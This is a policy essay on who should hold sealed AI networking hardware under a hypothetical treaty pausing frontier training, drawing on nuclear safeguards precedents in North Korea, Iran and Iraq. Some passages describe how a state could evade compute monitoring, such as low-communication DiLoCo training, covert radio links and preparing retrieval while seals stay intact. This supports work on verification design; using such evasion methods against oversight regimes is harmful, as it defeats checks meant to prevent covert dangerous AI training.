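# Who should hold sealed AI hardware: national, international or third-country custody

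## What hardware would be sealed, and what does holding it involve?

Custody of AI hardware means holding, under seal, equipment that states have agreed to take out of use. It could support proposals to stop or cap the training of the largest AI models. Each side would still have the machines it needs to break such an agreement, and one remedy is to remove a part that large training runs depend on and lock it away. The networking gear that joins AI chips into a single machine is a natural choice, because the chips can do much of their ordinary work without it. The state that owns the gear could keep it at home under foreign inspection, or an international body or another country could hold it. Under any of these arrangements, somebody might seize the hardware, either by taking it or by refusing to return it, in breach of the agreement. The owner might also have every right to the hardware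 but wait too long to get it working again.

As of early December 2026, no state has agreed to seal AI hardware. Such an agreement would mean little without the United States and China. At a September summit that produced no major breakthroughs, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The evidence on custody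 therefore has to come from precedents (mostly nuclear ones), published proposals and calculation.

### The parts of a training cluster

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model does its task well. The calculations run on accelerators, which are chips, such as data-centre GPUs, that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. A single accelerator would need centuries to train a large model, so developers connect many of them into a cluster. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a model at the frontier of capability may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run.

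Accelerators sit in servers, or nodes, which are mounted in racks. Short copper links usually connect the chips inside a server or rack. Traffic that goes further passes through switches, devices that direct data to the right machine. Copper carries very fast signals only a few metres, so longer links use glass fibre. At each end of the fibre, a small module called an optical transceiver converts between electrical signals and light. In most current designs a technician can pull the transceiver out by hand, although some newer switches have the optics built in.

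Training is the reason for all this equipment. In the most common scheme, the cluster holds many copies of the model, and each copy processes its own share of the data. It computes gradients, one number for each parameter, which give the direction and size of the adjustment to make. The copies then average their gradients so that they all make the same adjustment. At every step, each copy therefore sends and receives about as much data as the model itself contains. Serving the model to users, or inference, doesn't require this exchange, because each copy can take in text and produce text independently of the others.

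### How much removing the network would slow training

Training needs roughly 100,000 times as much traffic as serving, based on estimates in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (July 2026). For training, they used DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, a full set of gradients is 1.34 terabytes, which a node must both send and receive. With a training step about every ten seconds, that is about 2.6 × 10¹¹ bytes a second, which they round to 10¹¹. For serving, they assumed a group of 72 GPUs, each handling 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second at two bytes a token, for a total of about 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes a second.

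An earlier paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), estimated an even wider gap for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It put gradients at 131 gigabytes a second for a group of 128 GPUs and text at 85 kilobytes a second, a ratio of 1.5 million to one. Both estimates are rough and depend on the model chosen, but the gap would still be wide even if they were off by a good deal.

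Serving requires some fast links because the best models are too big for one chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that running one takes at least around ten chips, with efficiency gains up to perhaps 128. An agreement meant to spare everyday use would have to leave the links within such a group alone and remove the equipment that connects one group to another. It would also have to let operators load models. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting connections between groups to one megabit a second. Copying Llama onto its chips at that speed would take about 75 days, so they would allow a fast connection at intervals, for instance once every 48 hours. Sealing every switch in the building would prevent this, so some equipment would probably have to stay in place under supervision.

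Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested the comparison on a very small set of real machines, two servers with two GPUs each. Ordinary training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes a second of traffic between the servers. Answering text queries produced about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation, the most demanding of the permitted uses, peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second. They then tried to evade detection with DiLoCo, a low-communication training method in which each server trains alone for a long stretch (500 steps in this test) before averaging its results with the others. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to roughly 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the run, because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, far above the alarm threshold of one megabyte a second.

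This result is less reassuring for a store of networking gear than it sounds. A monitor catches bursts, whereas removing hardware is supposed to slow training, and how much it does so depends on the links that remain. Transferring 100 gigabytes takes about 28 hours at one megabyte a second, but only 17 minutes at 100 megabytes a second, a minor obstacle when the ordinary run must have lasted well over an hour. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, proposes replacing the fast cables between racks with plain copper connections that run at this higher speed. According to the post, limits on communication would probably do little to slow reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving scores, because most of that work is running the model.

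This is why Scher and Thiergart set their limit so low. They assumed that a cheat could exchange data a hundred times less often and also compress it a hundredfold, which would cut the traffic needed for training to 13.1 megabytes a second. They then chose a limit about a hundred times lower still. They would even consider a metal cage around each group of chips to block radio signals, since a hidden transmitter with the speed of a 5G phone might be enough to join a covert run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that evaders who spread their training out could still reach near-frontier scale. Removing the gear seems likely to make a large run much slower under present methods, provided the remaining links are slow, but nobody knows how long that will hold.

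Keeping networking gear in storage would delay the start of training after a decision to train. Nuclear de-alerting creates a similar delay. A state keeps its weapons but stores the parts separately, such as warheads away from missiles, so that nobody can fire them at short notice. The parallel is loose because an accelerator can still earn money without its cluster, whereas a missile is useless without its warhead.

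Most published proposals concern whole chips or data centres. Barnett's plan would gather all large groups of AI chips in monitored facilities. In Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario summarised in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), inspectors count chips and training is confined to audited clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would limit the computation used in training. Barnett's paper comes closest to sealing with a last resort for states that do not trust the monitoring, which could power off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors check. That would also end the income from serving models, whereas sealing only the network would largely preserve it. Scher and Thiergart address the network itself and think that simply unplugging cables would work, though perhaps not as a long-term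 solution. Their equipment stays in the data centre, however. The idea of moving it to a custodian is inferred from these proposals, and nobody has tested it.

### Breakout, retrieval and warning time

Breakout time is how long a state would need to get a forbidden capability after deciding to break an agreement. The Iran nuclear deal, for example, aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. *AI breakout time*, a forum post written in September 2026, applies the idea to an AI pause and proposes a breakout time of two to three years. The target is one year, and the rest is a margin for error, because AI models speed up the development of their successors, which makes the estimate much less certain than one for enriched uranium.

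Retrieval time is the part that custody affects most directly. It runs from the decision to take hardware back until the hardware works in a cluster again, so it includes transport, installation and testing as well as permission. For a state that depends on the stored gear,

breakout time = retrieval time + training time.

A state will buy or make new switches and transceivers if that is faster than recovering the old ones. Replacement time then counts toward the total instead of retrieval time, so storing the old parts somewhere more remote adds no further delay.

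Warning time is the breakout time remaining when other states notice. Suppose retrieval takes two months and training takes four. If inspectors find a broken seal on the first day, other states have nearly six months to respond. If the state instead leaves the store untouched and builds a network from undeclared equipment over the same six months, and other states find out only after five, they have one month to respond.

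Gan works with a close relative of warning time, the response window, in an economic model of a pause between a leading country and a follower. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader keeps its lead only when

D + ℓ < T,

where D is the time it takes to detect the breach, ℓ the time the leader needs to restart and T the time the follower needs to catch up. (The condition applies while the agreed pause still has long enough to run.) In Gan's illustrative calibration computing capacity goes on doubling every six months during the pause, so T shrinks from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A breach that takes ten months to detect leaves some margin at the beginning of the pause; a year later the follower has already overtaken by the time anyone knows.

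Gan does not model stored hardware, but the inequality suggests how it would matter. The follower's retrieval time adds to T, which helps the leader, but the leader also has hardware in storage, and its retrieval time adds to ℓ. If both sides take equally long to retrieve their hardware, the delays cancel and storage mainly speeds up detection, because an opened store is easier to notice than a hidden training run. If one side can retrieve its hardware sooner, it gains a head start, so the difference between the two retrieval times may matter more than the length of either.

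### Four elements of custody

In everyday speech whoever has a thing in custody simply has it. For sealed hardware it helps to separate four elements, because an agreement can put each in different hands:

- **Title** is legal ownership. It may well belong to a company, since private firms own much of the equipment in question.
- **Territory** is the soil on which the store stands. The state there, the host state, has police and courts that can reach the building whatever the contract provides.
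- **Possession** is physical control: who employs the guards and has the keys to the door.
- **Release authority** belongs to the person or body whose decision lawfully opens the store.

A bank's safe-deposit box shows how ownership, physical custody, release authority and legal jurisdiction can be separated. The customer owns the contents, the bank has the vault, and opening the box commonly takes a key from each. A court in the country where the bank stands can still order the box opened. Writers on AI governance have already proposed reassigning one of these elements, release authority. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes schemes in which the signatories jointly hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development by withholding its key, even though the machines stay where they are. Finke does not assume that such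 keys will be available, and also recommends allowing a state to withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. A store of sealed hardware would need some comparable rule for lawful release.

The three arrangements differ as follows.

| Arrangement | Title | Territory | Possession | Release authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National custody | Owner state or its companies | Owner state | Owner state, under outside seals and inspection | Owner state, on the agreement's terms |
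| International custody | Owner or the international body | Any state, including the owner | International body | International body |
| Third-country custody | Usually the owner | A state other than the owner, neutral or close to the rival | Host state or an operator it accepts | Whoever the agreement names: owner, host or both together |

In the first row, a seal is a device that shows whether somebody has opened a container. It does little to stop anyone from opening the container, so under national custody the owner can always get at its hardware, and the agreement depends on others noticing. In the other two rows, another party's guards or another country's border stand between the owner and the hardware. These two arrangements can overlap, since an international body has no territory of its own and might well rent a warehouse in a neutral country. This counts as international custody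 because the body has possession of the hardware and decides whether to release it, but the host state's police could still surround the warehouse.

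## How would a country keep its own hardware under international seal?

The owner state gives up least under national custody, since its equipment can probably stay in a building it already guards. The owner first declares what it has and where. Foreign inspectors check the declaration against the equipment and seal the crates or the doors. Cameras cover the store between visits, inspectors return at intervals to examine the seals, and the owner gives notice before moving anything. Nobody has written such rules for networking equipment alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has written similar rules for AI chips, and nuclear inspectors have used most of these steps for plutonium and uranium.

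### MIRI's rules for AI chips

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies to any collection of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most the draft allows for a training run, so the draft leaves smaller collections unmonitored. Chips in the same building count together even if they are not connected, so a data centre could not escape monitoring by removing its network switches.

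Each state has 120 days to bring its larger collections of chips into declared sites and hand over a register of them, including serial numbers where available and the interconnects that join the chips. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, it must give 14 days' notice and get approval from the treaty's technical body, whose inspectors may watch the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until that body certifies its destruction, so a state can't write chips off and keep them. The notice rule covers only chips, although the draft elsewhere defines AI hardware to include networking equipment. An agreement on sealed hardware would have to extend the rule to that equipment.

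Chips in large data centres may stay where they are and in private ownership, provided their owners accept monitoring. Owners of smaller collections might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The drafters want fewer sites partly to reduce the inspectors' work and partly because consolidated hardware is "easier to surveil and disable". The corresponding passage in a parallel text on the website If Anyone Builds It uses the word "destroy" for cases where a state persists in violating the treaty. The draft's closest provision to sealed storage is that where monitoring cannot establish what the hardware is doing, the state must switch it off and inspectors must keep verifying that it stays off.

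A state may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it must send its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment out of the country, to a place the treaty's Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. MIRI's drafters acknowledge that this goes beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. The council can order a state that stays in and cheats to relinquish hardware. But the council initially consists of the United States and China and takes such decisions by consensus, so either could presumably block an order against itself. As a last resort, the draft permits any party to act alone to disable or destroy the violator's hardware through sabotage or military strikes.

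### How inspectors watch a store of plutonium

The closest working model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities and over 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to figures MIRI quotes. *On the Application of IAEA Safeguards to Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium* (Shea, 1993) describes how the agency, where Shea then worked, could monitor a store of plutonium from dismantled weapons.

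A measuring station would check how much plutonium each container held as it arrived. Cameras would cover the storage halls, and neutron detectors at every entrance and exit would register any passing plutonium and its direction. Inspectors would later remeasure a selection of containers in case somebody had cheated the first time. Shea treated seals on individual containers as a possible extra, because applying and servicing them takes so much work. He expected the cost to depend mainly on the number of stores and little on the amount of material inside, so a single site would be cheapest.

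The same economics should apply to networking gear, but detectors will not work on it, because a transceiver fits in a pocket and emits nothing that a gate could pick up. Inspectors would have to search or X-ray what leaves the building, much as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let them weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to hold a missile. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes cameras that inspectors install themselves and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Scher and Thiergart think the joint monitoring is feasible in under two years. For small parts, sealed crates are probably worth the labour, since an intact seal saves inspectors from counting the contents again.

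### Surplus American material

The United States has accepted international inspection of nuclear material on its own soil. In September 1993, President Clinton offered to place surplus weapons material under IAEA monitoring, which the agency calls safeguards. An agreement in force since 1980 already provided the legal basis. Under it, the United States lists the facilities that the agency may inspect and leaves out any with direct national security significance, as White-Horton and Lane explain in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*.

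Inspections began soon after the US government chose a site. It listed about 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in September 1994, and the IAEA carried out its first inspection that same month (McGoldrick 1995). By about 2017 the agency had made more than 600 inspections at five Department of Energy sites. Several of the sites had closed or dropped out by then, and the plutonium from Rocky Flats and Hanford had been moved to a single store at Savannah River in South Carolina. White-Horton and Lane describe monthly inspections there. Evidently, material can be moved without ending the safeguards arrangement.

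But the United States placed only modest amounts of fissile material under IAEA safeguards. The president declared about 200 tonnes surplus in March 1995, according to *Offering excess US fissile materials for IAEA safeguards*. Whitworth's *Implementation of International Inspections in the United States*, written after mid-1998, reports that about 12 tonnes were under safeguards at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Rocky Flats, with another 26 promised. The United States chose what to submit, and it told the IAEA that it would not remove the Oak Ridge uranium for use in explosives. However, the agreement allowed it to withdraw material at will, as Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* points out.

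### The Trilateral Initiative and the store at Mayak

Russia proposed a stricter arrangement in 1996. Over the next six years, in the Trilateral Initiative, Russian, American and IAEA officials worked out how the agency could monitor surplus weapons material indefinitely, even plutonium still in the form of warhead parts. Their model agreement closed the gap in the American arrangement. According to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021), a state could not withdraw material it had submitted, and monitoring would end only in defined circumstances, such as when the material had been diluted until it was useless for any nuclear purpose.

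Inspectors had to confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without learning anything about the weapon's design. The three parties settled on a closed measuring box that used a green or red light to show whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. The box shut itself down if anyone opened it. American and Russian scientists kept working on a prototype after the Initiative ended, and by 2010 they had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials.

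Commercial switches should be easier to check, because a rival can often buy the same model. Inspectors would still want to know that the crates contained working, up-to-date equipment. They could perhaps plug in a random sample and see whether each switch carried traffic at its rated speed. This test would also give a yes-or-no answer, but nobody has tried it for an arms agreement.

Trust in the monitoring equipment was harder to establish. If the IAEA supplied it, the host would want to examine it by secret methods, and the agency would then need to make sure the host had not tampered with it. The host might also refuse to return it. The parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the Initiative ended before they could put this into practice.

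By November 2001 the two governments were very close to accepting the model agreement, according to Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the Initiative. It never took effect, mainly because the new leaders cared less about it. The Bush administration announced that it did not support the disarmament agenda that included the Initiative, and the Putin government was also less enthusiastic than its predecessor. A separate plutonium agreement in 2000 had already drawn attention away. In 2002 the parties declared the work a success and left each state to conclude its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither did. The parties had still not settled the cost or what would make a removal irreversible. Mayhew thinks that more time would have resolved these points, and that calling the project a feasibility study made it too easy to abandon.

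The Russian store was planned for Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals. Planning and building it took from 1994 to 2003, with substantial American funding. It accepted its first material only in 2006, after the two governments had resolved disputes about transparency, access and liability, according to NTI's *Mayak Production Association*. The United States wanted the building to hold only material from dismantled weapons, and Congress's auditors were still examining progress on this in GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999). An AI store would raise a similar worry, because a state could fill it with outdated switches and keep the best ones. Inspectors would therefore need to check the state's declaration against sales records as well as the contents of the crates.

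According to Kovchegin (2020), in *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition*, the Mayak store held 25 tonnes of plutonium in warhead cores. The Initiative had essentially settled how the IAEA would verify material there and at Savannah River. After the Initiative failed, the American store remained under the older voluntary agreement, and the permanent monitoring planned for Mayak never began.

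### The end of the plutonium agreement

The Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement of 2000, which had competed with the Initiative for attention, did no better. Under the agreement, amended in 2010, Russia and the United States each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. American officials estimated that the combined total was enough for about 17,000 weapons, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Terminates Plutonium Disposal Agreement With US* (2025). Russia suspended its part in October 2016 by a decree that cited unfriendly American actions and the "inability" of the United States to meet its obligations, according to *Russia suspends implementation of plutonium disposition agreement* (2016) from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts. Much of the dispute was over an American decision to change the disposal method without Russian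 consent.

In October 2025 Russia's parliament passed a law denouncing the agreement, and President Putin signed it on 27 October. According to IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), the agreement had never been in force, because Russia signed a ratification law in 2011 but never officially published it. The 2016 decree's ban on any military use of the plutonium seems to remain, since the new law did not change it. But the ban's legal status is unclear, and another decree could revoke it.

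According to Kovchegin, Russia had not disposed of any of this plutonium by 2020. All of it was still in Russian hands when the agreement ended, so Russia could leave without seizing anything. The episode is weak evidence of how tempted a state would be to take back sealed equipment, because Russia had about 88 tonnes of other weapons-grade plutonium available for its arsenal and hardly needed these 34. A state whose best networking gear was in storage might want it back much more.

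### Why a state might still prefer to keep its own hardware

The most obvious attraction of national custody is sovereignty. A government that keeps the hardware at home does not have to worry that a host country will refuse to return it or that an international body will dispute its release. The companies that own the hardware keep their title and can deal with their own courts. The United States and China would each accept intrusion without handing anything over, which may be the most either would agree to.

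Keeping the hardware at home under seal should also be the quickest arrangement to set up. Inspectors were at Oak Ridge within a month of its listing because the vault, the guards and the legal agreement already existed. The Mayak store took twelve years from the start of planning to the first delivery. An AI agreement could use ordinary warehouses, so it need not take nearly as long, but a new site abroad would still require negotiations over transport and liability that a locked hall beside the data centre would avoid.

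The cost of sealing looks small next to that of a frontier data centre, which runs to billions. Mayhew reports one unofficial estimate of $10 million a year for the Trilateral Initiative, covering equipment and inspectors, although the parties never agreed an official figure. Spreading the hardware over dozens of sites would cost more, which is another reason to consolidate it.

Secrets are also easier to protect, especially if the store is separate from the data centre. Inspectors could then check crates of switches without entering the rooms where a company runs its models or a military does its computing. MIRI's draft makes a similar allowance for sensitive facilities, where monitoring may be more automated and foreign inspectors may have less access. But each restriction on access leaves the rival relying more on equipment that it may not trust.

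### What happens when the owner opens the store

The guards work for the country that owns the hardware, so if its government orders the doors opened, the seals will not stop it and the inspectors can do little except report it. MIRI concedes that its methods for catching covert violations do not stop overt ones, for which it relies on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

How much the report is worth depends on when it arrives. With two months for retrieval and four for training, as in the earlier example, relying on monthly visits without a live signal could cost other states up to one of their six months of warning. But gear stored next door might be back in service within a week, and if training then took only a month, a monthly visit could leave them about a week. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

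Live monitoring would therefore be very important, but states may find it difficult to agree on. Mayhew expects that a modern version of the Trilateral Initiative's measuring box could have no internet connection, for fear of cyberattack. If states insisted on the same rule for cameras, inspectors would not learn of an opening until their next visit, unless they lived on site or had a separate secure line. Diplomacy would add further delay, since MIRI's draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself.

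A country would take longer to break out if it had less hardware. MIRI considers the objection that allowing any chips to exist makes breakout too fast, and estimates that a state might need a decade or more if the existing chips and the supply chain were gone. It decided against eliminating them because it wanted to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and it thinks monitoring with a credible threat of enforcement would be enough. Sealing the network is a milder measure, but if the hardware stays in the country, its owner keeps both the chips and the parts needed to reconnect them.

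The withdrawal clause would be hardest to apply when a country keeps its own hardware. Under the clause, a government that has decided to leave must spend its last year in the treaty exporting or disabling hardware it still possesses. Other states could threaten sanctions or an attack if it refused, but the drafters themselves cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite the sanctions that followed.

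## Have states taken back material that inspectors had sealed?

North Korea is the clearest case of a government taking back material under international seal. In December 2002 it cut the seals on about 8,000 spent fuel rods while inspectors watched, and by its own account it had extracted the plutonium about six months later. Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into monitored storage under the 2015 nuclear deal but later removed the monitoring equipment, so it is unclear how many it took back. Iraq secretly planned in 1990 to divert reactor fuel that inspectors were checking, but the Gulf War stopped it.

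### North Korea's fuel rods

The rods came from a small reactor at Yongbyon. A chemical plant on the same site could extract their plutonium, a step known as reprocessing. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze both plants, and the United States promised to arrange new power reactors and, in the meantime, heavy fuel oil. American and North Korean technicians packed the rods into 400 steel canisters and stored them in a pool, which IAEA inspectors fitted with seals and other devices. The technicians finished packing in June 2000, according to *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (2004), the US Senate testimony of Los Alamos scientist Hecker.

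The bargain collapsed in late 2002. In October the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium, and the consortium supplying the oil suspended deliveries from December. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. The IAEA urged North Korea the same day not to act alone. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records that the North Koreans had cut most of the seals at the reactor by 21 December, cut all those at the fuel pool on 22 December and moved on to the reprocessing plant over the next two days. On 27 December they told the inspectors to leave, and the last two were due to go on the 31st.

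North Korea took a day to open the pool. Other states had ten days' notice, and the inspectors saw it happen. Yousry Abushady, who headed the IAEA unit responsible for North Korea, recalled that the authorities covered the cameras and turned them to the wall, but that the inspectors still recovered the recordings from all 15.

Processing the rods took much longer. When Hecker visited in January 2004, the pool was empty. His hosts said they had reprocessed all 50 tonnes of fuel between mid-January and the end of June 2003. Hecker could not confirm this, but the dates are plausible, because the job would take a little over four months at the plant's stated capacity of 375 kilograms a day. The hosts also said they had needed three months to install and prepare equipment for turning the plutonium into metal. Hecker cites an estimate that the rods could yield 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, and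 the Congressional Research Service (2004) estimated that they could yield enough for five or six weapons.

North Korea had already claimed in April 2003 that the reprocessing was complete. Few believed the claim, and North Korea's later account contradicts it. With the inspectors gone, other governments knew that the store was open but had little idea how far the reprocessing had got. The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* described information about the steps North Korea had taken since the inspectors left as "totally unconfirmed". An AI agreement could have the same problem. A cut seal would show that a state had taken back its switches, but not when it had started a training run or how well the run was going.

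The long shutdown at Yongbyon also set back an unfinished reactor more than an intact one. The small, intact reactor had stood idle for eight years, and North Korea said it restarted in February 2003, within about two months of the seals being cut. Hecker found it running the following January. His hosts told him that a reactor ten times larger had been within a year of completion when construction stopped in 1994. By 2004 its concrete had cracked and its steel was badly corroded, and Hecker judged it much more than a year from completion.

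Sealed switches resemble the small reactor because they already work and a dry warehouse should do them little harm. A half-built data centre is more like the large reactor, so an agreement that halted construction might cause a longer delay than one that only stored finished equipment. States also should not rely on stored goods spoiling. About half the American canisters had leaked, but the North Koreans said they had removed the rods without major problems.

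### The response to North Korea

The diplomatic response was slow, considering how early the warning came. The IAEA's board passed a resolution on 6 January 2003, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, effective 11 January. The board referred the matter to the UN Security Council on 12 February. On 9 April the Council expressed its "concern", according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. If North Korea's dates are right, it had by then finished about half of the reprocessing. The Council imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

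The warning time was as long as the breakout time, but other states still did not stop the work, perhaps because they had no good way to. Negotiations eventually brought the inspectors back, and they resealed the site in July 2007. The seals at the reprocessing plant stayed in place for 14 months, until North Korea asked the IAEA to remove them in September 2008 and the agency complied. Inspectors left the country in April 2009.

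North Korea also argued that the freeze was legally based on its deal with the United States, which had stopped the oil shipments, and that the IAEA therefore had no say in lifting it. The agency replied that a separate safeguards agreement still required the seals. A similar dispute could easily arise over AI hardware if one side sealed its equipment in return for, say, relief from export controls, and that relief then ended. The agreement would need to specify whether the owner would be entitled to reopen the store, and who would decide.

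### The centrifuges stored at Natanz

Centrifuges are a closer match for networking gear than fuel rods are, because they are working machines that an owner can reinstall. They enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The 2015 deal, which also sent most of Iran's enriched uranium abroad, cut the number of centrifuges at its Natanz plant from over 16,000 to 5,060, according to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*. The other machines, about 11,000 of them, were moved to another hall of the same plant, under IAEA monitoring. Amano (2017), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran*, confirmed that surplus machines from a second plant, Fordow, had joined them by January 2017.

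Iran removed 4,112 basic centrifuges in about four weeks, or 147 a day, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*. It removed only six a day of the more advanced model. At the faster rate, carrying 11,000 centrifuges back would take about two and a half months, not counting the time to connect and test them.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran would need 7 to 13 months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, known as breakout. The lower figure assumed that Iran reinstalled its stored advanced centrifuges. The group challenged official statements that breakout would take more than a year, because it saw no reason why a state in a hurry would leave its best machines in storage. Iran never tested the estimate while the deal held, but the same reasoning applies to any AI agreement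 that counts only the hardware still in use.

According to the IAEA (2024), the agency had to check that the stored centrifuges were not removed except to replace ones that had failed. The United States left the deal in May 2018. In February 2021 Iran ended the agency's access to the workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges, and in June 2022 it removed all the surveillance equipment installed under the deal. The agency then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and how many it had, and the IAEA (2025) said this knowledge could not be restored.

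It is therefore hard to say how many machines left the store, or how fast. The 174 centrifuges that Iran started up in a new area of Natanz in late 2020 were not a new withdrawal. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said they had already been operating elsewhere, in remarks reported by Crisis Group. By June 2025 Iran had almost 22,000 centrifuges installed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025). The two plants had kept about 6,100 in January 2016, so the total had risen by nearly 16,000. That is more than Iran had taken out of Natanz, so Iran had presumably built new machines as well as reinstalling old ones.

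Losing sight of the workshops may have mattered as much as losing sight of the store. Even if every stored machine had stayed where it was, inspectors would not have known how many more Iran was making. A store of sealed switches would likewise be of little use without checks on manufacturers and imports. A register of serial numbers would help inspectors recount the sealed equipment after a gap in monitoring, but it would not help them find switches that were never registered.

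### Inspectors' knowledge after the strikes on Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because of undeclared material and activities at several sites, not because of the centrifuge store. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on the 13th. That morning Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in on the 22nd. The agency stopped its inspections and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its staff for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

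The strikes destroyed or disabled all the installed centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. But according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, some centrifuges probably survived. Just before the attacks Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency can no longer say where the uranium is, or how many centrifuges Iran has. A September 2025 agreement in Cairo set out how inspections would resume, but Iran declared it void that November. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. The United States and Israel began further attacks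 on 28 February.

In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Its only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Grossi had appealed to the Security Council in October for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

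In Iran's case, action did follow, but mostly by force and outside the IAEA. The IAEA's statute required its board to report the breach to the UN Security Council. The board put this off at meeting after meeting to give Iran more time, according to France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). On 9 September 2026, 15 months after the finding, the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran. Iran's foreign ministry replied that Iran had denied access because of the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

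The bombing destroyed a great deal of equipment, but it also ended most of the inspections that could have tracked what was left. Strikes to enforce an AI agreement, which MIRI's draft permits, could have the same effect. Switches are much easier to move than an enrichment plant, and after a strike nobody might know how many had been in the building.

### Iraq's plan to divert reactor fuel

Soon after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to build one bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel. France and the Soviet Union had supplied the fuel, which contained tens of kilograms of uranium and was under IAEA safeguards. Iraq's weapons scientists planned to extract the uranium chemically and have a weapon in roughly six months. That was about the interval between routine inspections, and Iraq intended to act before inspectors could react.

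Inspectors checked the fuel in November 1990 and found it in place. Coalition aircraft ended the work by bombing the site in January 1991, before Iraq had extracted any of the uranium for a bomb. The plan came to light only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programme, defected to Jordan. Detection took about five years for a scheme meant to take months, so the inspectors were lucky that the war had already stopped it.

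Iraq made its preparations away from the fuel, so checks on the fuel could not reveal them. A state planning to retrieve its networking gear could do much the same by laying cables, clearing rack space and training installation crews while every crate in the warehouse stayed sealed. These preparations would shorten the retrieval time, but inspectors who checked only the warehouse would find nothing wrong. This is a reason to inspect the data centres as well as the warehouse.

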